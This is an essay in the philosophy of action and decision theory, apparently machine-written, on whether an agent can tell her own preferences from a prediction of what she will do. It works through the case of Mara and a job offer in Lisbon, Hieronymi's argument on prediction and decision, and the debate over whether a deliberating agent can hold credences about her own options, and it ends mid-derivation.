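# Telling one's own preferences from a prediction of one's behaviour

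## The question and the terms it needs

People predict their own behaviour and hear other people's predictions about it. A friend says you will never leave this town, or a streaming service puts a film at the top of the page because its model gives you a high chance of watching it. Such predictions are often accurate, but they can also affect what a person does and even what she thinks she wants. It is then hard to say whether an accurate prediction reflected a preference she already had or created a new one. Philosophers of action, decision theorists, logicians and psychologists have each worked on part of the question of whether an agent can distinguish what it wants from what a model of it predicts it will do.

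### Mara and the job in Lisbon

Mara has been offered a job in Lisbon. A company has trained a program on ten years of her messages, and the program predicts that she will turn the job down. She reads the prediction, thinks for a week, and turns the job down. When a friend asks about it, she says she wanted to turn it down.

At least three explanations fit these facts. In the first, called *tracking*, Mara wanted to stay all along. Her messages were full of her sister's children, the choir, and complaints after every trip abroad, and the forecast came true because the program had detected from them that she wanted to stay.

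Or perhaps she had no settled view about Lisbon until she read the forecast. Reading it made her think about how much she has at home, and by the end of the week she wanted to stay and had reasons she would defend. This is called *steering*, because the forecast produced the preference.

Alternatively, the prediction may have left her wants as unsettled as before, and she turned the job down because going against it seemed pointless, or just tiring. This is *compliance*, and what she told her friend is then untrue, though she may well believe it. Steering and compliance are both ways of *acting out a prediction*, which means doing something because someone or something predicted it.

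The histories come apart when one asks what Mara would have done had the forecast been "accept".

| History | What the forecast did | Had it been "accept", Mara | On reflection she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Detected an existing want | still declines | stands by declining |
| Steering | Produced the want | accepts | stands by accepting |
| Compliance | Moved her to act without the want | accepts | does not stand by accepting |

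The compliance row assumes that Mara has no settled preference either way. If she had secretly wanted Lisbon and declined only because the program predicted she would, a forecast of "accept" would have let her do what she wanted, and she would have stood by accepting. The compliance row would then match the steering row, and the difference would be that, in the actual case, she turned down something she wanted.

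### Why the facts do not settle it

The forecast Mara received, the choice she made and the account she gave of it are the same in all three histories. The table's third and fourth columns describe events that never took place. The epistemic problem is to work out which history is the true one from what did take place, and Mara faces it as much as her friend does, unless she has some way of knowing her own mind that her friend lacks.

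The accuracy of the forecast does not help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why in the terms of machine learning. When a model predicts that a visitor will like a video and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. They measure a model by its risk, the average size of its errors on some body of behaviour. Write $\phi$ for the model now in use, $\theta$ for a new one, and $D(\theta)$ for the way people behave once the new one is in use. Then

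$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

This is a tautology, since the terms with $\phi$ cancel, but it exposes two ways of being right. A model can fit people as they already are, which keeps $\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))$ small; Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning. Or it can shift people towards behaviour that it predicts well, which makes the bracket negative, and this they call steering. Someone who sees only the final error cannot tell which of the two did the work. (Their "steering" is wider than the word's use here. It takes in anyone whom the forecast moves, whether or not she comes to want the thing, and so covers compliance too.)

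*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) draws this kind of situation as a causal diagram. Facts about a person influence both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast also affects the outcome. The table in effect changes the forecast while keeping every earlier fact about Mara the same. Under tracking, this change has no effect on her behaviour. Under steering, it changes her behaviour by changing what she wants, while under compliance it changes her behaviour without changing what she wants.

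A long run of correct forecasts would not settle the matter either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions match the distribution of outcomes exactly but explain none of the variance. Suppose a program gives everyone with a job offer abroad a 70 per cent chance of staying, and announcing that number leads 70 per cent of them to stay, more or less at random. The program's probabilities would then be exactly right even though it had detected nothing about any of these people.

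Even without feedback, a forecast can be right for reasons that have little to do with the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's questionnaire answers from their own text. It found that low average error was no evidence that the predictions captured the individual, because in many set-ups they stayed close to how people in general score. Similarly, if most people decline jobs abroad, a program that forecasts "decline" for everybody will be right about Mara. She would still have declined had it forecast "accept", so this lucky guess passes the table's test for tracking. To rule out such a guess, one has to ask whether the forecast would have been different had Mara wanted to go and everything else stayed the same.

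The journalist Ellie House realised in her second year at university that she was bisexual, and found that Netflix had already begun recommending films and programmes that seemed to fit. The *Everyday Philosophy* column about her story, carried by The New World and The New European, says that the videos did not make her bisexual and that the system had detected signs she had missed. That is very likely correct, but the evidence for it is mostly the background belief that film recommendations do not change anyone's sexuality. We have no comparable belief about Mara and Lisbon, because a week with a forecast could easily change someone's mind about a job.

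The distinction between steering and compliance has an older source in social psychology. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, reviews a model from the 1950s in which a person *complies* when she accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, and *internalizes* when the new behaviour fits her own values. He tested it on Black college freshmen, who heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation with a speaker who had power over rewards, was attractive, or was credible. The students then filled in questionnaires under different conditions. When the speaker had power over rewards, the change in attitude depended on surveillance by the speaker, but when the speaker was credible, it persisted without surveillance or any reminder of the speaker.

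So the two can differ in observable ways, at least across groups. But Kelman's model does not fully fit Mara's case. Her program cannot reward her, and she may follow it out of fatigue or fatalism, so "compliance" here covers more than it does in his model. He also needed a middle category, *identification*, for people who really change their beliefs but hold the new ones only while a relationship supports them. Some of what looks like steering may turn out to depend on similar support.

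### The same case with a self-image in place of the program

In a version of the case without the program, Mara makes the prediction herself. She thinks of herself as someone who stays put, because she remembers studying in her home town and once refusing a transfer to Madrid. On the evening the offer arrives, she predicts from this picture of herself that she will decline. She declines, and says she wanted to.

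Like the program, Mara's self-image uses facts about her to predict what she will do, and the same histories are possible. "I am someone who stays put" may be a fair summary of wants she has had for years. It may instead have made her want to stay, because she came to value being constant. Or she may have declined because that is what someone like her does, while caring very little about staying. If she had thought of herself as someone who goes, the entries in the table would be the same as they were for the program.

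A self-image can also lead a person to act against his own prediction. *Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist, 1967) describes a man named Jones who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better.

This version is harder than the original in one respect, because Mara's self-image has no clear starting date. She can try to recall what she wanted the week before the program's forecast arrived, but her self-image may have shaped the behaviour it is based on. Perhaps she refused Madrid because she already thought of herself as someone who stays. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the same loop in people's choice of media. Their interests guide what they select, and what they select changes their interests, so repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier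 exposure, or both.

A model of a person can also keep them from changing what they want. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises this worry about personal AI assistants, which could make people more predictable by reinforcing their existing preferences, and so make it harder for them to realise that they want something different. Suppose Mara wanted to stay, but would have changed her mind during the week without the forecast. Her want came before the forecast, as in tracking, but lasted because of it, as in steering. Real cases will often mix the two in this way.

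### The terms

A *preference*, or want, is a state that ranks options and disposes the agent to choose the higher-ranked one. Mara prefers staying to going if she ranks staying higher and would, other things equal, choose it. This definition takes a side in an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a tradition in economics that derives preference from choice. In its simplest form, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. By that rule, Mara preferred to stay in all three histories, because she chose staying when going was available, so the rule does not distinguish the histories. Adding more options would not help, since the histories differ in her response to a different forecast. Mentalists take preferences to be states of mind and choices to be actions, so someone can choose what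 she does not prefer. *Preferences* also lists a family of views on which preference is a disposition to act, or a disposition to feel better on imagining one outcome than another.

A preference can also be missing. The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that reflection would fill in exactly one way from gaps that it could fill in several ways. If Mara was unsure about Lisbon only because she had not thought it through, a good forecast could anticipate the preference she would reach. But if nothing about her yet settled the answer, she had no preference to detect.

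An *endorsed want* is one the agent stands by when she reflects on it and on her reasons for it. Someone who keeps opening celebrity gossip but wishes she didn't care for it has the want without endorsing it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, bases an account of authenticity partly on this kind of match between wants and endorsement, and argues that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires (their desires about what to desire) by relying on uninformative behavioural signals. Endorsement is a less demanding standard than the "ideally considered" preferences of some moral philosophers, those a person would have with full information, in a calm mood, and with no errors of reasoning. Mara can endorse a want while ignorant of Lisbon's rents. She can also endorse a want she acquired from a forecast, which is why steering differs from compliance.

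A *predictive model* of an agent is anything that uses facts about the agent to forecast her behaviour, such as a program, a friend's judgement or her own self-image. Programs like Mara's already partly exist. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults, and had it imitate each person on questions it had not seen answered. It matched 72.8 per cent of their answers to a general social survey. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent, and the people themselves repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers two weeks later. In economic games with real money, however, the interviews and survey answers did not improve its predictions over demographic facts alone. A job offer is arguably more like one of these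 games than like a survey question, because it has real stakes.

Medicine offers a closer counterpart. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to fine-tune a language model on a patient's own data, so that it can predict which treatment she would choose once she can no longer decide. The team has not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. Its earlier paper, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, cites models fine-tuned on the writings of individual philosophers, but those reproduced a person's style and arguments, not her medical choices. An incapacitated patient cannot act out the forecast, so neither steering nor compliance can occur. Both become possible again under a suggestion that Earp and colleagues report from two commentators, in which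 the program would fill in a living will for the person to approve or edit while she still can. Like Mara, she would then read what she will probably want and decide whether she wants it.

A *forecast* is a statement, based on evidence, of what the agent will do or how likely she is to do it, such as "Mara will decline" or "there is a 90 per cent chance that she will". A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mara's friend may have a credence of 0.9 that she will decline but never tell her, so she hears no forecast.

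You make a *decision* when you settle what to do based on the reasons for and against doing it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but you have settled on losing only in the second.

*Introspection* is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way not open to an outside observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to one's own mind, and to what is happening there now or was happening a moment ago. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, since anybody in the room could have learned it that way. She also cannot introspect that she will be depressed if her candidate loses in November, though she may be able to introspect her present attitude to the election. If Mara concludes that she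 must want to stay because she has refused every move so far, she is not introspecting, since her friend could draw the same conclusion from the same record.

### Three questions

Mara can ask what she wants, what she will do, and what caused her decision. People tend to mix up these questions in ordinary talk, but she can answer any one of them correctly while being wrong or ignorant about the others.

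*What do I want?* is about how Mara ranks the options now, while *What will I do?* is about a future event that depends on more than her wants. The company might withdraw the offer, or she might lose her nerve on the phone. On the night before she replies, under compliance, she could be nearly certain that she will decline and have no idea whether she wants to.

A person can ask *What caused my decision?* only after deciding, and a true answer has to fit what would have happened under a different forecast. Under steering, Mara may know that she wants to stay but be wrong about why, if she thinks she has wanted it for years. Under tracking, she could make the opposite mistake and suspect that the program's forecast caused a desire she had always had.

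Her reply to her friend, "I wanted to", can mean just that she wanted to stay, or that she declined because she wanted to stay. If she wanted to stay but declined because she had given up arguing with the program, only the first would be true.

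## Predicting what one will do and deciding what to do

Predicting that you will lose a tennis match and deciding to throw it involve different kinds of reasons. You may predict a loss because your opponent has won your last six matches and your knee is still sore. You may decide to lose because your opponent is your younger brother and he badly needs a win. Either way you could say "I'm going to lose," but the record and the knee are evidence that a loss is likely, while your brother's need is a reason to lose. His need wouldn't help a stranger bet on the match unless the stranger also knew that you meant to act on it.

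### Two kinds of reason

The philosophers G. E. M. Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire both distinguished predicting what one will do from deciding what to do. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) told predictions from statements of intention by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives. She thought it was not enough to say that we all feel the difference. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, discusses Anscombe's example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". If, when asked why, she says that she has failed every other exam in the class, she was making a prediction. If she says that she really wants to annoy her parents, she was stating an intention. Speaks notes that the answer "Because I always do what I want" is harder to classify. It looks like evidence that she will fail, but it is evidence of this only if she already intends to fail.

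In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's purchases don't match his own list, he has made a mistake and should correct his shopping, whereas if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. A forecast is like a detective's list written in advance, so someone who acts out a prediction is in effect treating a description as a plan. If Mara's program had predicted that she would take the job in Lisbon and she had declined, the prediction would have been wrong and she would have had nothing to correct.

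Hampshire (1967), in *Freedom of Mind*, added that if I have been unsure whether I will do something and become sure by thinking over the reasons, becoming sure amounts to deciding to do it. I need no inductive evidence (evidence from how I or others have behaved before) to say what I intend. But I do take on a commitment when I give a reason. If I say that I am doing something only because it will help my friend, I imply that I would at least have hesitated had I not believed it would help. Hampshire contrasts this with a man who believes something under hypnosis. When shown that his reason is false, the man finds another and never doubts the belief. By this standard, if Mara says she is staying only for the choir, she ought to waver when she hears that it is disbanding.

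### Looking at the matter itself

The distinction helps Mara only if she can tell which kind of reason she has. An observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans seems to offer a way to do this. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about governments and armies, just as you would if asked whether there will be a war. You do not search your mind for a belief. Philosophers use the term *transparency* for answering a question about your own attitude by considering what the attitude is about. *The Puzzle of Transparency* is about how this can work, given that facts about armies are not facts about your state of mind.

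How we know our own beliefs is fairly simple to explain. Once you have concluded that a war is coming, you believe it, so if you then say "I believe a war is coming", you will almost always be right. Alex Byrne has built a theory of self-knowledge on this idea. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) counts his theory among the "epistemic" accounts, which try to explain what justifies us in ascribing attitudes to ourselves.

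According to Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), Richard Moran thinks our relation to our own beliefs is distinctive mainly because we have authority over them as agents, along with a responsibility to fit them to the evidence. On this view, I can say what I think about the war because it is up to me to make up my mind about it. Hampshire held a similar view. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a man who says "I regret having done that" implies that his action is to be regretted. His statement then partly records a decision, as well as describing him.

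If transparency holds for wants, it should protect Mara from mistaking a forecast for a want. To find out whether she wants to stay, she would think about Lisbon, the job, her sister's children and the choir. The forecast does not belong on that list, because it is a fact about Mara, not about the job or her home. She would risk the mistake only if she treated her own mind as one more thing to gather evidence about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes a woman, Kate, who accepts a friend's mistaken opinion about what she wants. Kate wants to live in a city but has not reflected enough to realise it. She might have found this out by thinking about life in a city, but her friend's opinion gave her a reason not to bother.

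In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne argues that the account extends to intentions. The obvious way to extend it is to infer "I intend to stay" from "I will stay", as one infers "I believe there will be a war" from "there will be a war". Mara can safely make this inference only when her belief that she will stay does not rest on evidence about herself. If she believes it only because the program predicted it, she would wrongly conclude that she intends to stay. To check what her belief rests on, she has to ask herself Anscombe's question, "Why?"

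Transparency is weakest when applied to wants. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of Byrne's book, points out that Evans never suggested that his observation gave a workable account even of how we know our beliefs. Byrne applies it to desire, emotion, memory and much else. The simple answer for belief does not carry over to desire, because someone can conclude that a cigarette would be a bad idea and still badly want one. A man who has given up smoking and considers only the merits of cigarettes will wrongly report that he does not want one. He will learn of the craving from how it feels, or from noticing that he has reached into the pocket where he used to keep the packet.

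Habits raise a similar difficulty. Someone who checks her phone every morning before getting up may never have judged it worth doing, so thinking about its merits would not tell her that she tends to do it. Some wants also persist after a person has carefully judged against them. A woman can think for a long time, correctly conclude that she is better off without her former husband, and still want him back.

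Considering the object itself most reliably reveals the wants an agent endorses, since she is already thinking about the reasons for wanting it. She tends to miss the wants she does not endorse, and a program with ten years of data on her behaviour may well identify those better than she does. If such a program predicts that a man who has quit smoking will be smoking again by Friday, the fact that he sees nothing good in cigarettes is probably not a good reason for him to dismiss the prediction.

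Gertler raises a different objection, about belief. When you consider whether something is true, you may form a new belief instead of discovering one you already had. The same could happen with wants. If Mara first thinks seriously about Lisbon after reading the forecast, she may only then come to want to stay. She would be right that she wants to stay, but she could not conclude that she had wanted it before the forecast, as tracking requires. The forecast may also have affected what came to mind, even though it is not one of the things she should weigh. Reading "decline" could easily make her think about the choir before she thinks about the job.

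### Two standpoints

If predicting and deciding call for such different reasons, perhaps nobody can do both at once. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wanted to make room for human freedom alongside natural science. He argued that scientific methods cannot give us knowledge of the activity of the rational will. Many later philosophers dropped his metaphysics but kept his distinction between two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, I am a person like any other and can predict my behaviour from the evidence, while from the practical standpoint I have to choose what to do.

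The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi rejects this picture. In *Prediction and Decision*, she sets out two claims that people draw from it. The first is that when you make a decision, you can, or even must, ignore what you know from the theoretical standpoint. The second is that you cannot properly regard an act as certain while you are deciding on it, at least not from the same standpoint.

The second claim has some intuitive pull. If Mara is already certain that she will decline, it is hard to see what she has left to decide. Hampshire's view that becoming sure amounts to deciding also seems to support it, since anyone who is sure would then have finished deliberating. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hampshire, Stuart Newton (1914–2004)*, he also thought that people have a power, which nothing can remove, to "stand back" from any prediction of their future actions, and that by doing so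 they change the situation. (Whether a deliberating agent can have even an uncertain option-credence, a probability for an act she is still considering, is a further dispute, which Vavova discusses in *Deliberation and prediction*.)

Marušić and Schwenkler defend a related view in *Agency and Evidence* without relying on Kant. In their example, you are thinking of running a marathon that assigns places by lottery. You have an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if you get one and nothing outside your control goes wrong, an 80 per cent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but you cannot treat the two uncertainties alike, because you can make your decision to run conditional on getting a place but not on whether you will run. If you decide to run while predicting your own behaviour as the bookmaker does, you end up thinking "I will run, though there is a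 20 per cent chance that I won't", which they regard as incoherent.

They think the 20 per cent still matters, because it is evidence that running a marathon is hard. You should therefore ask whether it is worth the effort and, if it is, train properly and prepare for the morning when you would rather stay in bed. An injured ankle that morning would be a reason not to run, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not, so your decision was never conditional on your still feeling like it. In their view, predicting your own choice is a mistake because you treat the choice as a fact to discover, when you have to settle it by reasoning.

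They also grant that deciding to run does not always give you knowledge that you will. They compare this to working out a long sum by hand. If you learn that you often make mistakes in such sums, you no longer know the answer, even though you made none this time.

### Hieronymi's argument

Hieronymi wants to keep the distinction between prediction and decision but drop the standpoints. She argues this in a draft dated 20 April 2026, written for a talk to the Aristotelian Society on 18 May. The final version in the society's *Proceedings* may differ in argument or wording.

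She starts from the questions *whether you will lose* and *whether to lose*. Anyone could ask the first, about you or about another player. The second is not about anyone, and nobody else can ask it for you. Settling the first gives you a belief, while settling the second gives you an intention. The questions differ because different considerations bear on them.

Her next premise is that predicting that you will do something never amounts to deciding to do it. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you predict that you will go. That prediction will not make you walk. If the neuroscientists want you to walk intentionally, and not just to make your legs move, they must also make you decide to walk. You will then decide for a reason such as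 getting fresh air, not because of what you know about the chip. Kantians would agree, and many take this to support the two standpoints.

Hieronymi denies that it does, because predictions and decisions routinely interact. You might throw the match because you predict that you will lose anyway and want to save your strength. You might set off on your walk early because you expect the chip to make you go and would rather not wait. Some philosophers object that someone who reasons from predictions of her own voluntary conduct evades responsibility for it. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, replies that imperfect agents have to manage themselves, which requires taking into account how they are likely to go wrong.

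She then turns to the "happy cases", in which you predict that you will do what you would have yourself do. (The unhappy ones, where the two conflict, raise questions about weakness of will and bad faith.) For example, you are certain that you will marry your partner, and your certainty rests on the same grounds as that of your best friend, who knows what you care about and what you find convincing. This certainty doesn't prevent you from deciding to marry, and it would be unreasonable not to make the decision. Hieronymi's handout for the talk, *Decision and Prediction*, presents such cases as counterexamples to the claim that you cannot regard an act as certain while deciding on it.

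She thinks that claim seems plausible because people confuse a future that is *certain* with one that is *impervious* to their decisions. If nothing you decide will affect an outcome, there is usually no point in deliberating about whether to change it, and you should plan around it. This holds however sure you are of the outcome. She gives the example of a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever you do. You are uncertain whether you will fall ill, but you have no decision to make about it. In the happy cases, you are certain of the outcome partly because you are certain how you will decide. The remaining case, in which the outcome is uncertain and depends on your decision, is the ordinary state of someone who has not made up her mind.

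| | You are certain | You are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Your decision makes no difference | You will die some day | A genetic condition may become terminal |
| The outcome depends on your decision | You will marry your partner | You may take a job you are still considering |

Hieronymi has to answer another argument for the claim. Deciding whether to walk means choosing between walking and not walking, so it seems that you have to picture two futures and regard both as open, which you cannot do if you are certain which one will happen. She grants that the question has two possible answers but denies that you must seriously entertain both. When you settle whether twice two is four, you rule out the answer "no" without imagining a world in which it is correct. Similarly, a parent can decide to comfort a crying child without picturing a future in which she doesn't. The future has to be open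 only in the sense that it depends on your decision, and it can do so even when you are certain what you will decide.

### The friend who says you will adopt

A standpoint theorist can reply that Hieronymi has misdescribed the happy cases, because nobody in them is certain of an act while still deciding whether to do it. On this reading, you are certain that you will marry because you have already decided to. Your certainty is *practical knowledge*, which comes from having decided what you will do, whereas your friend's rests on evidence about you. And if you decide to testify because you are confident that your courage will hold, you are certain before the decision only that it will hold *if* you testify, not that you will testify.

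Hieronymi accepts part of this. If you try to predict your choice from the facts a friend would use, you are also going over your reasons, and you may make the decision along the way. She therefore uses a case in which your certainty comes from testimony rather than from your own view of the reasons. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust her completely on such things, so you now believe it too, and you admit to her that you know you will. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and you have not made it. You do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to.

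If the standpoint theorist is right, you must suspend your belief in your friend's prediction, or move to another standpoint, before you can decide. Hieronymi thinks you will instead become more confident in the prediction as you slowly come to see the reasons for adopting, because your friend evidently knows you well.

Hieronymi also returns to the neuroscientists, whom you now pay to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7.30 every morning. One cold morning you give up on the idea and settle on the couch with your coffee, still confident that they will change your mind. At 7.30 you think you may as well go after all. Hieronymi thinks you need not have lost confidence in them at any point.

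A defender of the standpoints could say that nobody is really certain about something so big on a friend's word. That may be true, but the claim was that certainty gets in the way of deciding, and nothing in the example suggests that deciding would become harder as your trust in your friend grew from strong to complete. A better defence is that the forecast plays no part while you weigh the reasons for adopting. Hieronymi can agree with much of this, since your friend's prediction that you will adopt is not in itself a reason to adopt. But a fact can be irrelevant to a question even if you believe it and keep it in mind while you answer.

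The marathon case is harder for her because the evidence conflicts with the decision. She thinks evidence of your weakness can inform both your plans and your prediction, but she admits in a footnote that she may still need to answer Marušić.

If Hieronymi is right, Mara can believe the program's forecast completely and still decline for the sake of her sister's children. But the adoption case could also be steering. You hear your friend's forecast, gradually come to see the reasons as she said you would, and are impressed by how well she knows you. All of this could also happen if her forecast had led you to find those reasons. Asking Mara why she declined may expose compliance, if all she can say is that it seemed pointless to go against the program. But it will not distinguish tracking from steering, because in both she declines for reasons she takes to favour staying.

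## Whether a deliberating agent can give its own acts a probability

On Wednesday, while she is still deciding, Mara might say there is a 70 per cent chance she will decline the job. Her friend could make the same estimate, but some decision theorists hold that Mara should not assign probabilities to her own options, called option-credences, while she is choosing between them. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up their case in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

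### Two versions of the thesis

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she does not give them any probability at all. Mara's 70 per cent is compatible with the weak thesis but not with the strong one. In Hieronymi's adoption case, you are certain on a friend's word that you will adopt a child but have not yet decided to. If that is possible, both theses are false. Even if it is not, the strong thesis is open to doubt, because Mara can have a credence of 0.7 without being certain of anything.

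In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replies that this version of the weak thesis is false for a trivial reason. While Mara deliberates, she is certain that she will either accept or decline, so she gives one prediction about her choice a probability of 1. He also distinguishes giving something a probability of 0 from ruling it out. If you had to pick a point on a line and thought every point equally likely, each would have probability 0, yet you could pick any of them. Levi's own weak thesis therefore doesn't use numerical probabilities, and instead requires an agent to regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out.

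Levi accepts the strong thesis more or less as Rabinowicz states it, but he does not think that an agent who assigns credences to her own options contradicts herself. In his view, she should not have such credences if they are to determine, as credences normally do, how much a gamble is worth to her.

### Betting on what you will do

If you would pay at most 2 for a bet that pays 5 if it rains, your credence in rain is 2/5, or 0.4. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this way of measuring credences fails when the bet is on your own act. Suppose that act A is worth 10 to you and act B is worth 9, on the same scale as the money. A bookmaker offers you a bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if you do B.

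| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
| Do B | 9 + 5 − 2 = 12 | 9 |

You do best to take the bet and do B. This holds even if, before the offer, you thought you had only a 1 per cent chance of doing B, since you can make the bet win. Now suppose the bet costs 0.40 and pays 1. The ratio of price to payout is still 0.4, but B with the bet now yields only 9.60, so you refuse the bet and do A. You would, however, take a bet that costs 8 and pays 10, although its odds are far worse, because B would then yield 11. You take the bet only if the net winnings exceed 1, the amount by which you prefer A. Your willingness to bet therefore depends on the stakes and on how much you like the two acts, and does not measure your prior credence that you would do B.

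Rabinowicz points out that the argument assumes you are sure you will do B once you have bet on it. If you bet and then do A, you end up with 8. If you think you will do B with probability $p$ after betting, the bet is worth $12p + 8(1-p)$, which is more than 10 only if $p$ is above one half. Spohn's argument depends on your being certain that you are rational. If you can also work out which act is rational, you are certain what you will do, but the weak thesis rules out that certainty.

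Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it requires only that you think it likely that you would bet and then do B. The offer itself then raises the probability of B, so your response cannot measure what the probability was without the offer. But this version also applies to acts in the distant future. A bet offered today on whether you will move house next year would give you a motive to move, so by the same reasoning you could have no credence about that either, yet Levi himself allows agents to predict their future choices. You can block this result by imagining that you forget the bet as soon as you place it, so that it gives you no motive next year. This doesn't work if you are choosing now, because you have no time to forget the bet before you act.

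With that addition, Rabinowicz accepts that deliberating agents have no betting rates for their present options. He concludes only that credences need not match betting rates, not that a deliberating agent should do without credences about her options. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) makes the same point with a simpler example, insomnia. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. Nobody would infer that he had no credence before the bet.

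Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an option-credence. You commit to a price for a bet on B, and the other party then decides whether you must buy the bet or sell it. Suppose your credence in B is 0.3 and the bet pays 5. At a price of 2, you expect to lose 0.50 if you have to buy. At a price of 1, you expect to lose 0.50 if you have to sell. You expect to break even either way only at 1.50. The commitment gives you no motive to do B or to avoid it, provided you have no idea whether you will buy or sell, but people usually have some idea. The result also depends on using a cautious rule for choosing under such uncertainty, which ranks options by their lowest expected value. Rabinowicz notes that under Levi's own rule you should refuse.

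### Levi's version

In Levi's argument, the bookmaker offers you a bet on A, the act you prefer. The bet costs 5 and pays 5 if you do A. Taking it and doing A yields 10, which is still better than doing B for 9. You would therefore pay any price up to the full payout. In an ordinary bet, you would pay that much only if you were certain of winning. So if your credence equals your betting rate, you are certain that you will do A. B is then no longer a serious possibility for you, and by Levi's weak thesis it is no longer one of your options.

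The same reasoning applies to any choice in which an agent prefers some options to others. If she had option-credences, the only options left to her would always be the ones she may rationally choose. Principles of rational choice would exclude none of these options, so she could not use the principles to keep herself from choosing badly. Levi grants that this outcome is not contradictory, but he finds it unacceptable and gives up option-credences to avoid it.

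Rabinowicz objects that you may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he had better not accelerate. Likewise, you may be willing to bet on A and do A, yet hesitate to bet if you doubt that you will do A. Levi answers that such doubts have no place in his example, because betting and doing A together is an option you can simply choose. If you had to consider the bet alone, with A out of your control, you would no longer be deliberating about A.

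That answer seems right, but it shows only what someone will do once she has compared her options and trusts herself to act on the comparison. Hájek objects that you may be sure you will choose rationally and still not know which option is rational, which is why you deliberate. An agent so ideal that she saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate. Rational people may also reasonably doubt their own rationality. On Wednesday, Mara has not yet worked out how the choir compares with the job, so Levi's bets cannot show that she is certain of anything.

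### What use the number would be

If option-credences do not guide bets, they may have no function. To evaluate declining, Mara has to consider what would probably follow if she declined and how much she would like it, and then do the same for accepting. She does not need the probability that she will decline. Spohn concluded that it makes no sense to attribute such a probability to her, and Levi calls option-credences that do not guide bets a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

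Rabinowicz first replies that a useless credence may still be harmless. If Mara had good evidence last month that she would turn down any job abroad, she still has it, and starting to deliberate has not undermined it. Hájek adds an argument from Edward Elliott. On the orthodox theory, your preferences about events you cannot influence also play no part in your choices, yet you plainly have them.

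Rabinowicz also thinks option-credences can be useful. Someone with little time may reasonably spend less of it on an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take. Option-credences also help explain why some deliberations will not settle. In the story "Death in Damascus", Death is waiting for a man in one of two towns and is very good at predicting where he will go. Suppose the man's credence that Death is in a given town equals his credence that he will go there himself. If he is 70 per cent confident that he will go north, he gives himself a 30 per cent chance of surviving there and a 70 per cent chance in the south, so he starts to favour the south. As he does so, the north begins to look safer. If he adjusts in small steps, he ends up 50 per cent confident of going to each town.

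Brian Skyrms built a general theory of deliberation out of this kind of adjustment. As Hájek explains it, the agent calculates the value of each option from her present credences, raises her credence in the options that do better than her current state of indecision, and repeats. Game theorists also use option-credences. The standard account of a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals, assumes that each player knows how likely every player, including herself, is to make each move. Rabinowicz reports that such uses did not persuade Spohn, who thought that decision theory was about which option is best, and that nobody has an adequate theory of how people arrive at it.

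Removing option-credences also removes others. Suppose Mara thinks her sister will be upset with probability 0.9 if she accepts and 0.1 if she declines, and overall gives a probability of 0.3 to her sister's being upset. Writing $E$ for that event and $A$ for accepting, the probability calculus gives

$$P(A) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \neg A)}{P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \neg A)} = \frac{0.3 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.25$$

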